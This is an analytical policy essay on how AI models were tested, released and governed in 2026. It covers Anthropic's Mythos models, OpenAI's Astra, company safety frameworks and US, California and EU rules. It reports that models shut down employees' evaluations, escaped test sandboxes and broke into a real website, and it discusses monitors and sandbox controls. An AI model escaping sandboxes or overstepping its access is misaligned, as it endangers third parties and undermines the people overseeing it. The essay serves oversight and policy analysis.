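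The Firefox test left out some of the browser's normal defenses, and almost every successful attack used the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. These limits make the result less alarming, but Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when researchers removed those two flaws. In outside tests, it was the first model to complete a simulated company-network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. But the simulated company had no active defenders, and the model failed to find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

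Any head start that defenders gained from keeping the model from the public would last only until another developer built one with similar skills. A model that is better at exploiting flaws than at finding them is most dangerous to people who are slow to install updates, because attackers can study a flaw once the fix is public.

### Who gets access first

Selective access favors the organizations that receive it. A large software company in the program could search its products for flaws with a tool that its smaller rivals couldn't buy. Regional hospitals and town water utilities also have systems to protect, usually with fewer staff. Anthropic chose the partners, but it also sells its models to such companies and so has an interest in pleasing them.

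There is a good argument for giving organizations access based on how important their software is. When the maker of a popular browser fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, while a hospital with the same access would mainly protect itself. But updates to common products don't fix the custom software that many hospitals and utilities depend on, so those organizations would need their own access or help from someone who has it.

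Admitting everyone with a legitimate need would defeat the purpose of a limited release. If each partner had an independent 0.1% chance of letting an attacker obtain the model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 partners and about 63% with 1,000. A company could make a small program fairer without making it much larger by publishing its criteria, accepting applications, reserving places for maintainers of small but widely used projects, and letting an outside body review its choices.

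Anthropic had the greatest advantage. Its staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the April announcement and could apply it to research and engineering as well as security.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as two configurations of the same new model. Fable 5 was for general use and ran with safety classifiers, while Mythos 5 went to selected partners without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic had previously restricted who could use its most capable type of model, but now it made that type generally available and limited what most people could do with it. A US government order soon interrupted access to both configurations.

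This reduced the unfairness but did not end it. An independent security researcher could now use a very capable model for ordinary programming. But defenders also write attacks to test their own systems, and Anthropic had said in April that it planned to block most requests for help with this in general releases. Those blocks would affect the researcher but not a partner with Mythos 5.

This approach lets Anthropic adjust a classifier without retraining the model. Anthropic can also withdraw either configuration because it keeps the weights on computers it controls. But both configurations use the same model, so safeguards against customer misuse do not give Fable 5 better judgment than Mythos 5. The behavior of Mythos 5 in the July tests was therefore relevant to both.

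### Why internal use is live use

A company may describe a model as unreleased even when hundreds of its employees rely on it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that staff used Mythos Preview extensively for research, model training, security work and building safeguards, sometimes with little human involvement. The model shut down evaluations belonging to real employees and posted a web page that was publicly accessible.

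Internal use can also do damage that spreads to other systems. An agent that works on training could corrupt the data for the next model, and one that writes code could leave a flaw for a later model to exploit. These mistakes could remain even after the company stopped using the agent. Anthropic judged the overall risk of such harm to be very low, though higher than for its earlier models. It also admitted that it had made errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and that these reflected a standard too low for more capable models.

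People outside the company don't usually know when this stage begins. With Mythos Preview, they learned of it six weeks later. Some models may have no public release, which is when outsiders would normally take a closer look. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a "Model 2" that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and is kept for internal use. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The same report disclosed that, in one instance, unmonitored agents without restrictions had access to sensitive resources.

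Since the July incidents, Anthropic has extended its automated review of transcripts to most of its staff's internal use of agents. It is also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

### The 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further step, a 14-day wait between training each model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The wait is an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it could become longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's voluntary measures as first steps toward laws he would like to see, including one to prevent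 full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

The wait applies to research on capabilities, so it does not by itself keep a new model out of other internal work. Under this rule, Mythos Preview could still have shut down other people's evaluations on the first day. How much the wait improves safety will depend on what Anthropic does in the meantime. Safety researchers could learn a great deal about how the model behaves in long, real tasks if they use it under close monitoring, but nobody will learn much if it sits unused for two weeks. If 200 researchers each had 100 interactions with it a day, they would have about an 18% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 interactions within one day, and about a 94% chance within 14 days.

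The wait also slows development slightly. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He estimates that keeping a 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed that the law require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland welcomes both waits, partly because companies would practice holding a model back, but he wants longer ones.

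All these forecasts are very uncertain, and the one for the longer wait assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. But Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier, and the company has an incentive to define that narrowly. Model 2 would have been a good test of that definition, because it was somewhat better than anything Anthropic had released, but the company did not consider it a leap like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

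## Who approves the next stage for an AI model

Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier, and therefore when its 14-day wait applies. Most gates for AI models work this way. An AI developer mostly follows a policy that it wrote and can rewrite, whereas a drug company needs a regulator's permission before it first gives a new drug to people, and a robotaxi company in California needs permits from two agencies. Governments have begun to add rules, but few of them cover the tests that went wrong in the summer of 2026.

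### Inside the companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy. Staff experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models, and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release. Afterward they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board and whose members may not directly own company stock. They need approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers already create.

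Several groups can object, but none has a general veto. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report policy breaches anonymously. Since April, the trust has been able to demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). The reviewers publish an opinion, which the company may ignore. Without a request from the trust, Anthropic must commission such a review only if the public report omits information an outside researcher would need and a model could either replace the company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

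The policy covers some internal deployment, including any model that does large-scale research with full autonomy. But Anthropic can publish its analysis up to 30 days after determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, so outsiders may learn of a decision after the company has carried it out. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that in the original policy, Anthropic also promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. In the current one, Anthropic explains that it can't commit to its full recommendations alone, because less careful developers might then set the pace.

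OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates advice from decisions more clearly. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or their designee then decides. The group can't delay a decision by withholding its advice, and the leaders it advises appoint its members for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision, a stronger formal power than Anthropic's reviewers have.

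OpenAI's framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, and to agents for internal use if they are a substantial advance. A model with "High" ability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release and, if the field is hacking, before large-scale internal use too. A model with "Critical" ability needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the document, praises its attention to internal use but criticizes it for not specifying how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

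OpenAI first applied the Critical rule to Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had been holding back. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold and said the company judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release.

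Within 25 days, OpenAI had assessed the danger, chosen the safeguards and approved them. Smaller-scale training had continued under stricter controls, so whether OpenAI followed its own instruction to halt depends on when it considered the safeguards specified. It may well have decided correctly, but its framework did not require anyone outside the company to agree. Who does the work behind these decisions is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded that team in July, which the company disputes.

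A forum called Launch Review approves model releases at Google DeepMind, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). A council of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, complements the forum. The directors may be able to object to a launch, but Google does not describe the council as an appeals body.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm. Before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment, but only for models with advanced abilities in AI research, so a model that was dangerous mainly because it could hack would not trigger an internal review. *Google DeepMind’s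 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new section on governance thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

### What Anthropic asks of outside evaluators

In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices. Evaluators should run tests offline by default and verify before every evaluation that the sandbox's only outside connection leads to the model itself. They should let the model try to break out beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. They should confirm that each task has a solution, and run a monitor that ends any session in which the model leaves its scope.

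These practices address most of what went wrong in July, but Anthropic does not name anyone who checks that its partners follow them. The evaluator inspects its own sandbox, and Anthropic takes part in the decision only when a test of an unreleased model needs internet access. Anthropic can stop working with a careless partner only if it finds out about the carelessness, and the open connection at Irregular went undiscovered from January to July.

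Irregular's mistake also affected a second developer. On July 29, two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular about its findings, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had reached the internet in similar exercises. One of them had broken into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. In early August, Meta disclosed a comparable break-in by one of its models and also blamed a testing company's misconfiguration, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. If several developers use the same supplier, one independent inspection of its sandboxes would protect them all, but separate promises to each client could leave the same fault in place.

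An independent inspector would also avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic is setting conditions for organizations that are supposed to judge its models. The conditions are sensible, but a developer with this power could cite safety to refuse a test it expected to fail.

OpenAI has begun letting some evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants. They will assess the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Their work could reveal much more about how OpenAI makes decisions than the summer investigation, in which METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to assess the company's response. The assessors' role is still to evaluate, which doesn't give them the power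 to withhold approval.

### The United States: a license in all but name?

An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department has used a stronger power, export controls. On June 12, it forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Access returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

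In October 2026, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the result is a licensing system in practice. The incentives support this argument, because a developer that has seen a competitor lose its two best products within days of launch has good reason to treat a government request as an order.

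Two interventions arguably don't establish a licensing requirement, because a license is permission that everyone must obtain beforehand. The government acted against Anthropic's models after their release, and a developer that declined to share a model early might face no penalty. This legal distinction is fair, but it is of little use to a company planning a launch.

A formal license would be better for developers in some ways, because a licensing law would normally specify the evidence an applicant must provide, set a deadline for the decision and allow an appeal. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without published criteria, companies don't know what would satisfy the government, and the public can't tell whether Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same standard.

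Early access would also come too late to affect much internal use. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced its limited release, so a 30-day early access period would have begun 12 days after they started. The government also might not have learned anything about the sandboxes in which outside companies were testing the model.

### California: rules for internal use

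California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, covers companies' internal use of their own models. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively internally. The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

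The law does not require state approval at any stage. It mainly makes a company's own promises enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a company that promises little has few obligations under it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European requirements. The framework covers released models and "in some cases" internal ones, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight.

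The law also sets a high threshold for harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Incidents in 2026 such as a break-in at one company or a malicious package with 15 victims fall far below that. Under SB 53, giving a model to an outside organization mainly for evaluation is not deployment, so Anthropic could send a model to Irregular without first publishing the report required for a new release.

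### The European Union: consent and a way back

The European Union's AI Act contains the closest equivalent to the rules for drug trials. Articles 57 to 59 concern "regulatory sandboxes", which are programs in which a company develops or tests a system under an authority's supervision, rather than sealed computers. The company and the authority agree on a plan, which can include tests on real people, and the authority can suspend a test if it finds a serious risk and no way to reduce it. The company remains liable for harm to others.

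Articles 60 and 61 allow some real-world tests outside these programs. Suppose a company wants to test applicant-ranking software at a real employer. Because hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the company must submit a test plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit decision. The test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.

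Applicants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The company must make sure people can reverse or disregard the software's decisions. After a serious incident, the company must reduce the risk immediately or suspend the test. Police can test some systems without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people involved.

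An agent that emails strangers would have trouble meeting the Act's conditions on consent and reversal. If the Act had applied to Anthropic's form-filling exercise or AISI's cyber test, the evaluators would probably have had to use copies of websites or find willing participants.

But the Act would not have applied to such tests even inside the EU. Article 60 covers systems for the listed high-risk uses when a company tests them for their intended purpose. A general-purpose model solving a hacking exercise doesn't fit this description. The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need approval before a test or a release.

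Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the articles on real-world testing apply from August 2, 2026, when the European Commission also gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The conditions for testing such systems could therefore apply well before those for selling them.

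### Who would have had to sign?

One way to compare these arrangements is to ask who would have had to approve an internet connection before a security test like those of 2026.

| Arrangement | Whose approval a connection would need |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Nobody's; it has no rule for test environments |
| Anthropic's practices for evaluators, since August 2026 | The evaluator's, after working out with Anthropic whether monitoring is adequate |
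| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | More than one person's, if the connection counts as a change to critical infrastructure |
| Google DeepMind's safety case reviews | Nobody's; they concern launches and some large-scale internal deployment |
| US executive order | Nobody's; it concerns access before release |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody's, unless the company's own framework requires it |
| EU rules on real-world testing | A national authority's, but only for listed high-risk uses |

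OpenAI's rule comes closest to requiring a signature. For models with High abilities, its framework calls for the company to authorize, document, test and approve every change to its systems, and for several people to review changes to critical infrastructure. That review resembles the two-person rule that Hawaii adopted after its false alarm. But OpenAI's rule governs its own systems and does not specify who must approve a connection or what evidence they need. The EU's rule for trading algorithms is more precise because it requires a designated person to authorize each deployment.

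Requiring a signature would have helped in only some of the 2026 cases. AISI and Anthropic had deliberately connected some tests to the internet. Under such a rule, someone would have had to ask for permission and give a reason. At Irregular, nobody knew there was a connection to approve. At OpenAI, the agents got out of the test environment on their own, so nobody was asked to approve it.

A better rule would require a named person to sign, before the first run of any test meant to be offline, that they had tried to reach the internet from inside the sandbox and failed. Software could repeat the check before every later run, since there are too many runs for a person to sign for each one. This would probably have exposed the open connection at Irregular. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from finding a new flaw, so a test of that kind also needs a monitor and a person with the authority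 to end it.

Anthropic has already used a gate of this kind in training. In April 2026, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10% of them and required staff to certify each repaired environment before it could be used again. Some problems still got through because reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The certification did not cover the outside security tests in which the July incidents occurred.

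OpenAI has since strengthened its technical controls. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This faster halt would have saved little time on July 19, because most of the delay came before anyone decided to stop the runs. The automatic stop is more valuable because it doesn't depend on someone making that decision.

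### Should an outsider have to agree?

The main reason for outside approval is that the people who decide don't bear all the risks, as the software maintainer and the Philadelphia police discovered. The company also has the best evidence and can choose how to interpret it. OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how much one organization may decide alone, even when it acts cautiously. Anthropic accepts the general argument. Its scaling policy states that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate.

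Delay is the most obvious drawback. The 19 days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also affected customers who were using them to find and fix security flaws. If every test needed an official's permission, evaluators would run fewer of them, and companies might release models with less evidence. The EU's 30-day deadline keeps an overworked authority from blocking a test indefinitely, but it can also let a dangerous test go ahead without anyone having read the plan.

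Expertise is harder to guarantee. Few people outside the leading companies know how their newest models behave, and a regulator that depends on the company's explanation may approve the next stage without much scrutiny. In the 2006 London drug trial, neither the drug regulator nor the ethics committee questioned the short intervals between doses. Independence doesn't ensure good judgment either, since AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for its own cyber tests.

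A government can also misuse the power to approve a release. It could favor a politically connected company, punish one that criticizes it, or demand early access to a model for intelligence agencies. The American arrangement offers little protection against this, because the government can intervene without publishing its criteria. Outsiders therefore have little means of ruling out an improper motive for the June order against Anthropic, though the lack of published criteria doesn't prove there was one. Published standards, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would make abuse harder, but they would also slow some decisions.

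These objections are much weaker when the approval is for a sandbox rather than a model. An inspector can check whether a computer can reach the internet without knowing whether a model is well aligned. The check is quick, has a clear result, and leaves little room for politics. It also protects people who never agreed to take part in the test. Governments could reasonably require independent inspection of sandboxes for the most dangerous tests now, while they work out how an outside body should judge a release.
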